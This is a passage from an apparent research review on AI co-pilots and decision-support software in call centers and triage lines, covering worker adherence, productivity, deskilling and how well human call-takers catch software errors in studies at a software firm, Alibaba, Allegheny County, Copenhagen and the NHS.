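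The full data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 had the tool at some point. With it, workers solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a rise of 15% from a starting average of 1.97. A 2023 version of the study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, put the gain at 14%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Neither customer satisfaction nor the share of problems solved, which was 82% before the tool, changed by a statistically significant amount, so the gain was almost entirely in speed.

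The productivity gain went mostly to weaker and newer workers. The lowest-performing fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth's rate did not change significantly. Workers with two months' experience did as well with the tool as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. The time saved also varied by topic. Chats about the most common topics became about 10% shorter, and chats about moderately rare ones became 14% shorter. Even new workers know how to handle common problems such as a password reset, but few will have dealt with a rarer one such as an unusual tax problem.

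The tool changed what workers wrote as well as how fast they wrote it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar chats were in meaning, from 0 to 1. Before the tool arrived, workers' chats scored a steady 0.67 against their own earlier chats. Afterward the score fell, especially for weaker workers. The similarity between the weakest and strongest workers' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Changes in what customers asked about could explain part of this, but the results suggest that optional text can shift a whole workforce's wording.

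### Who followed the suggestions

Adherence averaged 38%, but the middle half of individual workers' monthly figures ranged from 23% to 50%. Adherence varied about as much within a single team or office as across the company, so the variation does not seem to come mainly from some supervisors pushing the tool harder than others.

Workers who followed more of the AI's suggestions gained more from using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped workers by how often they followed suggestions in the first month. Productivity rose 10% among the fifth of workers who followed the fewest and close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. Following more suggestions might not have helped the workers who followed fewer, since they may have ignored the AI because its advice was less useful to them.

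That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because their low adherence rose over time. The third of workers with the lowest initial adherence, under 20%, increased it by more than half within five months, while the highest third stayed at just over 50%. People with more than a year in the job began at 30%, compared with 37% for those with under three months, but the gap closed by the fifth month. Individual workers' adherence also rose, so the overall increase was not just because skeptics quit.

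Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that adherence may have increased because workers learned that the suggestions were good, or because some came to rely on them too much. The second explanation fits the best workers better, since they increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else but gained little speed and lost some quality. Pay may also have contributed, since a worker with a bonus for chats per hour has a reason to send an adequate draft instead of taking a minute to write a better one.

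### What happened when the tool failed

Workers who only paste in suggested answers may lose the ability to work without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare them to drivers who follow GPS directions and learn less about the area than people who use a map. They could test this because the AI sometimes crashed and was unavailable for a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, a software engineer crashed it while testing how much load it could handle, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped to almost 100%.

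During these outages, workers were roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they first got the tool, whereas a loss of skill should have made them slower. The gain grew with experience of the AI. Workers were much faster than before if an outage came three months after they got the tool, but not if it came after one month.

Workers who followed the AI closely in their first month handled chats much faster during AI outages than they had before the tool, while those who often departed from its suggestions showed no such improvement, even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. Someone who never pauses to recap the problem, for instance, won't discover that customers like it. The company's own coaching was a weak substitute, because managers reviewed few chats and often just told workers to reduce their handle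 time.

High adherence can therefore be a way of learning the job, and a worker who overrides nearly everything may miss something useful. But the outage evidence is thin in several ways:

- Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Taken literally, they imply that workers saved more time when the AI was down than when it was working, since the normal saving was 10% to 15%. A likelier explanation is chance, or a difference in the chats that happened to arrive during outages.
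- Chat length was the main outcome, because the researchers had no chat-by-chat record of whether the problem was solved. A worker may be faster because they diagnose faults better, or because they have picked up some stock phrases and a habit of moving customers along.
- Workers chose how closely to follow the AI. People who are keen to learn may follow more suggestions and also improve more for other reasons.
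- The baseline is workers' speed before they had the AI. The test says little about people who have never done the job without it, and they are the ones most likely to miss out on basic skills.

The evidence counts against a rapid loss of ability, at least as measured by speed. It does not settle whether workers are deskilled in Braverman's sense, which concerns who holds the knowledge of how to do the work. The supplier took the best workers' habits from their chats and passed them on to newcomers, who then reached in two months a standard that normally took six. This is close to what Braverman described, except that the newcomers seem to have kept some of the knowledge themselves. The experienced workers' skills became less distinctive, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that companies generally do not pay top workers for supplying the examples an AI learns from.

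### Alibaba's randomized trial

Alibaba tested its tool on Taobao, its main shopping platform, where workers deal with questions about refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees after a chatbot fails to resolve them. The work is much faster than at the software company. An average chat lasted just under eight minutes, and workers typically handled two or three at once.

The trial ran for four weeks from January 23, 2024, and involved 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. Alibaba randomly gave the tool to 2,895 of them and left the other 3,045 with their usual software, which included a searchable library of stock replies. Ni and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba, analyzed about 2.56 million chats. Because assignment was random, managers could not bias the average results by choosing who got the tool.

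The tool used Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, and was active only at the start of a chat. It offered a diagnosis, such as a delayed exchange, and a proposed next step, such as speeding up the exchange. The worker could send this text with one click, copy and edit it, or write something else. A person sent every reply in this trial, though Alibaba has separately tested an AI that talks to customers directly.

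Workers used the AI in 21.5% of all chats. The average across worker-days was higher, at 28.7%, because it gives quiet and busy days equal weight, and workers used the tool less on days when they handled many chats.

Ni and colleagues report that 17.9% of workers never used the tool and 6.2% used it in every chat. However, their chart shows worker-days, according to the note, so some of these workers may have used the tool differently on other days.

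When workers used the AI's text, they usually sent it unedited. They did this in 17.1% of all chats and edited the text in 4.4%. Over the four weeks, unedited use rose steadily while edited use stayed about the same. Workers may have learned when the drafts were good enough to send, or they may have stopped reading them so carefully, but usage logs can't distinguish between these explanations.

Workers used 22.8% of the AI's suggestions that matched the problem category they had to record at the end of each chat, and 19.1% of those that did not. This small gap may understate how selective workers were, because the measure is crude. Ni and colleagues matched suggestions to categories by keyword and counted many vague ones as mismatches, including some that a worker could reasonably send, such as an offer of after-sales support.

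Workers' survey answers did not entirely match the logs. Alibaba surveyed workers anonymously five months after the trial, and two-thirds of the 834 respondents said they tended to follow the AI at peak hours or when their workload was high. During the trial, however, a given worker was slightly less likely to use it with more chats open, by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat. Habits may have changed in five months, and a busy hour is not quite the same as several open chats. Still, companies should not rely on surveys to learn how workers use a co-pilot under pressure.

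### The effect of having the tool and the effect of using it

Most workers with the tool did not use it in most of their chats, so Ni and colleagues estimated its effects in two ways. One, the effect of access, compares everyone who had the tool, whether or not they used it, with everyone who did not have it. A company can use this estimate to predict what will happen if it gives workers the tool and lets them decide when to use it.

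Finding the effect of use is harder. Comparing chats in which workers used the AI with chats in which they did not would be misleading, because workers with lower ratings used it more. The AI would then take the blame for their lower ratings. Ni and colleagues used the random assignment instead. Workers with access received customer ratings that were 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale, and access raised their use of the AI by 22.8 percentage points. If access helped only through use, the effect of going from no use to use in every chat is:

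0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points

The table gives both estimates for each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Estimated effect of going from no use to full use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 8.2% shorter | 32.3% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.2% shorter |
| Average customer rating, out of 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.18 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 1.2 points lower | 5.4 points lower |
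| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

The 32.3% figure is a logarithmic approximation, which overstates large changes, and the exact reduction is about 28%. The time saved is small either way, because identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds on average. Access to the tool saved about three seconds at this step and six over the whole chat.

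The calculation assumes that access to the tool has no effect unless workers use it. Ni and colleagues checked this by looking at workers who had access but never used the tool, and found no significant change in their results. But the estimate for full use extrapolates well beyond what workers did, and assumes that the suggestions they ignored were as good as the ones they picked. If workers had any skill in choosing, forcing them to use every suggestion would achieve less than the table implies, and might do harm. The large numbers in the right-hand column are therefore a poor argument for making suggestions compulsory.

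The tool made customers happier with the conversation but no more likely to have their problem solved. Before the trial, customers came back about the same problem within three days after 39% of chats, and the tool did not reduce this (last row of the table). Ni and colleagues point to Alibaba's standard procedures, which set out what workers may offer and did not change during the trial. The AI helped with diagnosis and wording, but the company still decided the remedy.

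The AI's effects on the conversation lasted after it stopped making suggestions. Workers replied faster near the end of the chat and sent a larger share of the messages. Customers wrote shorter messages, gave more one-word confirmations and uploaded fewer photographs. Ni and colleagues take this to mean that customers had to do less. Having fewer photographs of the product may make it harder for workers to notice when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. But repeat contacts did not rise on average, so the drop in photographs does not seem to have led to more failures.

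### Why the best workers' service may have gotten worse

Quality fell among top performers in both studies. At the software company, the best fifth of workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers. Ni and colleagues, who divided Alibaba's workers into five groups by their customer ratings before the trial, estimated a larger decline.

| Group, by rating before the trial | Share of chats in which workers with access used the AI | Average rating before | Average rating during | Estimated effect of access on rating |
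|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | No significant effect |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

Customers of the top group were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. None of the other groups had a significant change in repeat contacts.

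Brynjolfsson and colleagues say suggestions may distract the best workers or tempt them to send an acceptable answer instead of writing a careful one. Sending the easier answer would be over-reliance, and it would also affect later versions of the AI, because the supplier keeps training it on top workers' chats. So far the researchers have found no sign that the AI is getting worse. Workers who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

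Ni and colleagues rejected over-reliance as the main cause at Alibaba. The top group used the AI less than half as often as the bottom group, and the survey found that high performers were more skeptical of the tool's quality. The top group was also no less selective, since both groups were only three or four percentage points more likely to use a suggestion that matched the recorded problem than one that didn't. Top performers didn't lose time double-checking suggestions either, because they decided in six or seven seconds, about as quickly as everyone else.

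Ni and colleagues propose that the tool disrupted how top workers handled several chats at once. They estimate that going from no use to full use would increase these workers' time away in other chats by 23.8%, though this result is only marginally significant. Replies would take 8.6% longer overall and about 17% longer in the final stage of a chat, when the AI was no longer making suggestions. More customers would also come back within ten minutes. A worker who finishes the opening of one chat quickly may start another, so the first customer waits longer for a reply than before.

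This explanation fits the timing of the delays better than over-reliance does, but Ni and colleagues present it only as suggestive. Their case against over-reliance also has a gap. They show that top workers used the AI less often, but not how carefully those workers thought when they did use it.

Both explanations may be right, because the jobs and the workers were different. A software worker diagnosing a 40-minute problem has a lot to lose by settling for the AI's first answer. A Taobao worker with three open chats and fixed procedures has less to work out but must keep track of more. Alibaba's "top performers" were the best-rated among workers with less than a year in the job, while some of the software company's workers had much more experience.

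Neither explanation covers a simpler possibility, regression to the mean. Some workers have high ratings in a given month partly because they were lucky with their customers, and their ratings will tend to fall the next month with or without AI, while unlucky workers' ratings will tend to rise. This would produce gains at the bottom and losses at the top, as in the table. Comparing the best-rated workers who had the tool with the best-rated workers who did not would account for this, and Ni and colleagues say that random assignment provides this comparison. However, the adjustments they list are for individual workers, calendar days and some features of the previous day's chats, but not for how each rating group would have changed over time anyway. The estimated effects are also close to the simple before-and-after differences. This problem does not affect the average results for all workers,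 but it makes the sizes of the gains and losses at the two ends uncertain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean. They plotted problems solved per hour for weaker and stronger workers and found improvement at every level. But this check covered productivity, and the decline was in quality. Their separate analysis by experience is better evidence, because the longest-serving workers also had small declines in quality. A lucky month doesn't affect length of service, so at least part of the decline at the software company is probably real.

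### What newer models might change

Both tools are old by the standards of late 2026. The software company's workers used a model from the GPT-3 generation, and Alibaba developed its tool in 2023. In their research review, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that most experiments tested GPT-based models or specialized tools, and few tested other leading models. They also warn that inexperienced people's gains from using AI on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", in which they submit its output unchanged and learn nothing. The outage results are some evidence against passive pasting among workers who followed GPT-3's suggestions closely, while the growth in unedited use at Alibaba is compatible with it.

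Today's models write better answers and handle a wider range of questions, so workers would probably have good reason to accept more of their suggestions. But relying on them more could weaken the learning seen during the outages. The GPT-3 tool made no suggestions in about a third of chats, and workers followed well under half of the suggestions they did get, so they had plenty of practice writing their own replies. They would get much less practice with a co-pilot that almost always gave a usable answer. Better tools may also make people less careful. Ni and colleagues cite an experiment with recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), who found that workers often put in less effort as the AI improved.

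It is harder to predict how a better model would affect the top performers' decline. If they were accepting mediocre drafts, better drafts should reduce or eliminate the decline. If they were switching between chats too quickly, a better model could make it worse by saving more time at the start of each chat and giving them more opportunity to open another.

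## Whether call-takers catch the machine's mistakes

Workers at the software company followed 38% of the AI's suggestions, but that figure does not measure how many bad suggestions reached customers. Researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong to tell whether workers catch errors, and the usage logs at the two companies gave at best a rough idea. Some public telephone services offer better evidence. At an American child-welfare hotline, a fault produced wrong risk scores that researchers could later recalculate. At Copenhagen's emergency line, a national registry later confirmed which patients had had a cardiac arrest.

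### Three numbers behind an adherence rate

Let *w* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong suggestions that the worker follows, and *r* the share of right suggestions that the worker rejects. Then:

adherence = (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) + *ws*

The first part of the sum is the right suggestions that the worker follows, and the second is the wrong ones. Suppose a co-pilot makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 are wrong, so *w* is 10%. The table shows five workers who might receive these 1,000 suggestions.

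| What the worker does | Right suggestions followed, of 900 | Errors passed on, of 100 | *s* | *r* | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 38% at random | 342 | 38 | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| Follows 380 right ones and no wrong ones | 380 | 0 | 0% | 58% | 38% |
| Follows 280 right ones and every wrong one | 280 | 100 | 100% | 69% | 38% |
| Follows every right one and no wrong ones | 900 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
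| Follows 90% at random | 810 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Three of these workers have the same adherence rate, 38%, but one passes on 38 errors, another passes on none and the third passes on all 100. The worker with perfect judgment has a rate of 90%, which a manager could easily mistake for blind trust. An adherence rate proves that errors are getting through only when it is higher than the share of suggestions that are right. If 900 suggestions are right, a worker who follows 950 must have passed on at least 50 errors. But a company can make that calculation only if it knows *w*.

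A better measure of judgment is the rate at which workers follow correct suggestions minus the rate at which they follow wrong ones, (1 − *r*) − *s*. It is zero for anyone who chooses at random, however often they reject suggestions, and 100 percentage points for someone who is always right. Alibaba's workers scored about four points when suggestions were counted as correct if they matched the recorded problem, which is a crude test.

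To measure *s* and *r* accurately, a reviewer has to establish the right answer without relying on the evidence that misled the AI. For the kettle refund, that means checking the courier's record. The reviewer also needs many cases. A review of 1,000 suggestions would include only about 100 wrong ones, so an estimate of *s* near 38% would have a margin of error of almost ten points either way. If the co-pilot were wrong only 1% of the time, the same review would include about ten errors, too few to assess any worker reliably.

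Even with accurate values of *s* and *r*, the formula doesn't account for the different mistake a worker may make after rejecting a bad suggestion. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although refusing a refund to someone who is owed one differs from granting one a day late. And it covers only suggestions the AI made, so it misses cases in which a co-pilot should have warned the worker and did not.

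### Trusting too much and too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite ways people misuse a tool's advice. One is automation bias, which means following the tool despite available information that shows it is wrong. This can lead to an error of commission, such as refusing the kettle refund although the customer clearly said "thirtieth". It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. For instance, if the co-pilot never brings up the article about faulty products, the worker may not think to offer a free repair.

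Workers can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which shows up as a high *r*. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. A busy worker may also simply not look at the screen, or may have decided what to say before the suggestion appeared.

A high *s* does not prove automation bias, which requires that the worker had a chance to recognize the error. For example, a worker who took over the kettle call after a transfer could pass on the error without ignoring any evidence, so telling that worker to be more skeptical would achieve little.

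In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, time pressure and complex tasks tend to increase over-reliance, while seeing a tool repeat the same mistake reduces reliance. Most studies of automation bias concerned diagnosis or aircraft cockpits, where the person could in principle discover the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concerned forecasts, such as future sales or students' grades, where even the best predictor will often be wrong. Call-center work includes both kinds of task, since a worker can look up a delivery date but can only predict whether an angry customer will cancel their contract. The same worker might trust the co-pilot too much about delivery dates and too little about cancellations.

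### When the software's questions did not fit the caller

Telephone workers had to deal with mistaken software long before language models. Expert systems, which became popular in the 1980s, apply rules or stored cases written by specialists to the answers a user types in. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen (2000), in *Expert systems in (inter)action*, studied one for diagnosing faults in copiers and similar machines over the telephone. They criticized developers for concentrating on how to divide tasks between machine and person. Developers hoped to put most of the necessary knowledge into the software and leave the user to enter data and retrieve information. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen thought the harder problem was to build tools that allow for the basic differences between how people act and how machines operate. The developers' plan also makes oversight harder, because a call-taker who knows only how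 to enter the customer's answers has nothing to compare the diagnosis with.

NHS Direct, a 24-hour health advice line in England, instead gave an expert system to registered nurses, who already had expertise. The software took them through a series of questions and then recommended anything from home care to an ambulance. From 2001 every site used the same program, the Clinical Assessment System (CAS). According to Hanlon, Strangleman and colleagues in *Knowledge, technology and nursing*, its purpose was to give callers a standard level of advice whatever the nurse's background.

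The software's questions often suited a typical patient better than the person on the line. Hanlon, Goode and colleagues, in *NHS Direct*, analyzed transcripts of 120 calls and found that nurses sometimes departed from the software's procedures. Callers use words such as "burning" or "stinging" for different sensations, and some callers were relaying what a child or an elderly relative said hurt. Because the first answer might be wrong, nurses had to work out what the caller meant before entering it.

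Smith, Valsecchi and colleagues (2006), in *New Knowledge and New Constraints*, watched nurses at two NHS Direct sites and interviewed 64 nurses, managers and other staff. Nurses could not skip CAS questions, even when they realized the program was on the wrong track, but they could change the final recommendation if they recorded a reason. One nurse gave the example of a caller with vomiting and diarrhea who also took insulin for diabetes. The standard advice for an upset stomach might be unsafe for that person, and nothing on the screen mentioned the diabetes. The nurse had to recognize that the diabetes mattered, which took medical training as well as attention to the call.

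Nurses could also disagree with the software less visibly. O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues (2004), in *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct*, interviewed 24 nurses at 12 sites in 2000, when the service still used three older programs. Experienced nurses knew which answers led to which recommendations, so they could choose a guideline and a route through it that would produce the advice they already wanted to give. Some sites prohibited nurses from "downgrading" a recommendation to something less urgent, but nurses could avoid this rule by steering the software to the less urgent recommendation.

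Steering distorts any count of overrides, because the record shows a nurse agreeing with the software when the nurse actually made the decision and steered the software to match. O'Cathain and colleagues think that nurses gradually absorbed the software's script until it felt like their own knowledge, so a nurse might sincerely report a judgment as independent when it had come from the program. Nobody could tell these two kinds of agreement apart from the records alone.

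*Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues, 2005) concluded that nurses put their own expertise first and used CAS in a range of ways. The paper expected management's attempt at standardization to have only limited success, partly because rules capture only some of what experts do. But interviews suggest that nurses did not always exercise their own judgment. One told O'Cathain and colleagues that when similar calls kept coming during the Christmas rush, they could end up "just going through the motions". Another said that everyone treated the software as a bible for the first six months. Nurses also relied on it when a call fell outside their own specialty, and one interviewed by Smith and colleagues sometimes followed CAS even when its direction seemed clearly unnecessary, for fear of litigation if something went wrong.

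Managers wanted nurses to disagree with the software occasionally. A national manager told Smith and colleagues that nurses should change about 15% to 20% of recommendations, and that a lower rate meant they weren't thinking. The manager also said that the service's few adverse incidents tended to involve nurses who had not used the software at all. Like an adherence rate, this target doesn't measure whether nurses change the right recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a nurse who changes 150 at random will correct about 15 errors and interfere with about 135 sound recommendations, while another nurse who changes 150 could correct all 100 errors.

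These studies explain how and why call-takers work around software. But they did not compare the nurses' decisions with what later happened to the patients, so they cannot show whether the overrides were right. Managers also chose most of the nurses whom O'Cathain and colleagues interviewed, and may have picked good ones.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about suspected abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that reduced hundreds of items in government records to a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimated each child's chance of being removed from home, and another the chance of another call about the child. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the case. If a child scored 18 or more for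 removal, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. Workers could still close such a case without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores without parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw. They analyzed 11,802 cases from before and after the launch, excluding those where the law required an investigation or one was already open. The fault made this test possible, because giving hotline workers false scores on purpose would have been unethical.

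The workers paid at least some attention to the software. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, but among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Call-takers did especially well when the score was too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the rest. Call-takers were about as likely to investigate a high-risk family whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

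Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all cases with the mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of those labeled by mistake, so they were only modestly more likely to reject the label when it was wrong. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

In the formula, *s* was 57% for the mandatory label. Workers would have investigated many of the families anyway, so the label didn't cause all of those investigations. Supervisors also had a say whenever a worker wanted to close a labeled case, so the figure reflects their judgment as well as the workers'. The difference between low and high scores may arise because a worker who finds a serious incident in the file has specific evidence against a low score. When the score is too high, the worker can only point to the absence of anything alarming,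 which is harder to defend if a child is later hurt.

De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the results as evidence for keeping people in the loop, and suggest why these workers did well. The workers could hear the caller and open the records themselves, which still held the history the software had missed. They also had time to look, and because they had screened calls before the software was introduced, they knew how to read a file without a score.

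A more modest interpretation is that workers formed their own view from the call and the file, and so avoided acting on many of the bad scores without noticing anything wrong with them. That protects families just as well, but the workers would probably not have alerted the county to the fault. The test was also easier in some ways than catching an ordinary AI error. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and "wrong" here means that the score differed from what a working model would have produced. If a working model's score was also wrong for a family, this comparison would not reveal it.

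### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen trial tested the opposite danger, that people would neglect a correct alert. When someone's heart stops, a bystander needs to start chest compressions at once, so the dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from what the caller says. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed emergency calls as they happened and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in emergency calls. They could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

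Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software flagged a suspected cardiac arrest in 5,242 eligible calls, and a computer randomly chose whether to show or hide each alert. Blomberg and colleagues then narrowed these to 654 calls by keeping only those in which the registry confirmed an arrest and removing some others, such as those in which someone had already begun resuscitation.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
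|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests the dispatcher missed | 22 | 32 |
| Average time from the alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds after the hidden alert |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant, and the alerts did not lead dispatchers to begin resuscitation instructions sooner. In 22 cases, the software displayed a correct alert but the dispatcher still did not recognize the arrest.

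Those 22 cases give an *r* of about 7%, which seems low. But dispatchers also recognized over 90% of the arrests when they could not see the alert, so most of the apparent compliance was agreement. A company that measured only how often dispatchers went along with correct alerts would have greatly overestimated the software's influence.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible because dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of arrests. The observed improvement of 2.6 points would be worth having if it were real. Dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts and done better on calls where the software gave no alert, which would have hidden some of the effect.

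The dispatchers had good reason to be cautious. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show an alert, 2,122 were false alarms (*w* = 82%). The software also gave no explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers could not see which words had triggered an alert and judge whether they mattered. Because Blomberg and colleagues left false alarms out of the main comparison, the trial provides much evidence about dispatchers' neglect of correct alerts and almost none about how well they recognized wrong ones.

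When the stakes are this high, it may make sense to follow advice that is usually wrong. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more emergency ambulances (a 2.7% increase), or about 28 for each extra arrest recognized. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else those ambulances would have been doing. A dispatcher can't work that out during a call, so the service has to decide in advance how much weight to give an alert.

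### What clinicians add when they review the software's advice

Research from 2025 examines people correcting software during phone calls on a much larger scale, although the calls themselves are older. NHS 111, which replaced NHS Direct, mostly uses call-takers with no clinical training, who follow a program called NHS Pathways. *Risk work in NHS 111* (2017) describes these call-takers as a new type of health worker. Nurses and paramedics handle some calls later and may depart from the program's recommendation.

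Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, studied 972,221 calls about children in northern England between 2014 and 2017. When a clinician was involved, 31% of families were advised to care for the child at home, compared with 0.9% when only non-clinical staff were involved. Families also seemed to trust the clinicians more. Those advised to stay home had 36% lower odds of going to an emergency department within two days if the advice came from a clinician. The children who did go were not significantly more likely to need admission to hospital, but few families ignored the advice, so that estimate is imprecise.

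The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to override. Clinicians received the more complex calls and those that needed a clinical opinion, and Lewis and colleagues could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records, such as age and type of complaint. The clinicians also had more training and more freedom than the other call-takers, so giving the same freedom to staff without that training might produce quite different results.

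Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* by studying 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 that went through two assessments. A non-clinical call-taker first assessed the patient with NHS Pathways, and then a clinician called the patient back and used a different program.

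The clinicians removed many false alarms. At the first stage, 70,428 patients were rated as needing care within two hours, and 21% of them went to an emergency department within a day of the clinician's assessment. The clinicians gave that rating to only 19,984 patients, of whom 46% went. But they also missed more of the urgent cases. Of the patients who went to an emergency department, clinicians had rated 80.4% as needing care within six hours, compared with 93.5% at the first stage.

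The difference was larger for the sickest patients. Emergency departments judged that 3,003 patients needed immediate or very urgent care. The first stage had rated 53% of them as needing care within an hour, while the clinicians had rated only 23% that way. In 493 of these cases, the clinician had decided the patient could wait longer than six hours.

The first stage was designed to be cautious, so most of its errors were false alarms. Reviewers who see many false alarms tend to lower the rating, which reduces *s* for the false alarms but raises *r* for the real emergencies. A service that judged its clinicians only by how many unnecessary visits they prevented would not notice the increase in *r*.

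Sexton and colleagues also found that the quality of the check depended heavily on the clinician and the length of the call. Patients rated non-urgent had 66% higher odds of needing hospital admission after calls of under five minutes than after calls of ten to 15 minutes. These odds also varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95% of clinicians, after adjusting for patients' symptoms and other recorded differences.

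Comparing the stages requires some caution. Patients heard the clinician's advice last and presumably often acted on it, which makes the clinicians look better at predicting who would go to an emergency department. A patient's condition may also have changed between the two calls. The clinicians were also doing more than approving or rejecting a recommendation, because they had a new conversation and used different software.

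### How far the findings carry over to commercial call centers

The services differed in what call-takers knew, what evidence they had and how freely they could depart from the software's advice.

| Service | Training | Evidence besides the software's advice | Freedom to depart from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS Direct | Registered nurses, with at least three years' experience by the time of CAS | The caller's answers, tone and medical history | Could change the final advice, though some sites banned downgrades in 2000 |
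| Allegheny hotline | Workers who had screened calls without a score | The caller's report and the family's records | Needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with the mandatory label |
| Copenhagen emergency line | Nurses and paramedics with extra training | The caller's description | Could ignore any alert |
| NHS 111 clinicians | Mostly nurses and paramedics | A new conversation with the patient | Could depart from the program's advice |

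Authority alone was clearly not enough. Copenhagen's dispatchers could accept any alert at once and still missed 22 cardiac arrests that the software had identified. The NHS 111 clinicians used their wide freedom to correct many errors but introduced others. In Allegheny, evidence that did not depend on the faulty calculation seems to have helped most. The courier's record would do the same on the kettle call. A worker's freedom to reject a suggestion is much less useful without such evidence.

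Training is the most obvious difference between NHS Direct and commercial call centers. Smith and colleagues point out that the nurses brought professional knowledge to the job, whereas commercial workers usually arrive without any relevant knowledge. A new commercial worker is therefore in much the same position as a nurse dealing with an unfamiliar condition, and nurses in that position tended to follow the software. But commercial workers often need to know much less. They can learn in a few minutes that a refund period runs from delivery, whereas it can take years of practice to recognize a dangerous combination of symptoms. Workers should find errors about simple rules easiest to catch, and errors in technical diagnosis or complicated financial questions hardest.

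The form of the advice matters too. A risk score or an alert leaves the call-taker to choose the words, but a co-pilot often supplies a complete answer, sometimes with reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether explanations would have helped in Allegheny. Showing workers the data behind a score might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records. The delivery date in the kettle suggestion could easily persuade a call-taker of the same thing.

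Commercial co-pilots probably make far fewer mistakes than the Copenhagen software, which was wrong in four alerts out of five. The Copenhagen dispatchers were constantly reminded that the software might be wrong, but a worker whose co-pilot is right 98% of the time rarely is. The telephone studies don't test software that accurate, so the Allegheny workers' success is weak evidence that call-center workers would catch an occasional mistake in a fluent and usually accurate draft.

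Call screeners in Allegheny may not keep catching the software's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined after the software arrived would do as well as those who had learned to screen calls without it. A commercial call center that gives new workers a co-pilot from their first day may never have had anyone who learned the job without one.

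## How call scoring and time targets make disagreement costly

A worker who spots a mistake in a suggestion still has to decide whether to correct it. Suppose the worker on the kettle call remembers that the customer said "thirtieth", spends a minute finding the courier's record and grants the refund. The customer gets the money the shop owes her, but the extra minute lengthens the worker's handle time, and if software grades the call, never offering the voucher may lower the worker's score. How the employer uses those two numbers will affect whether the worker corrects the next mistake.

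### From a recording to a score

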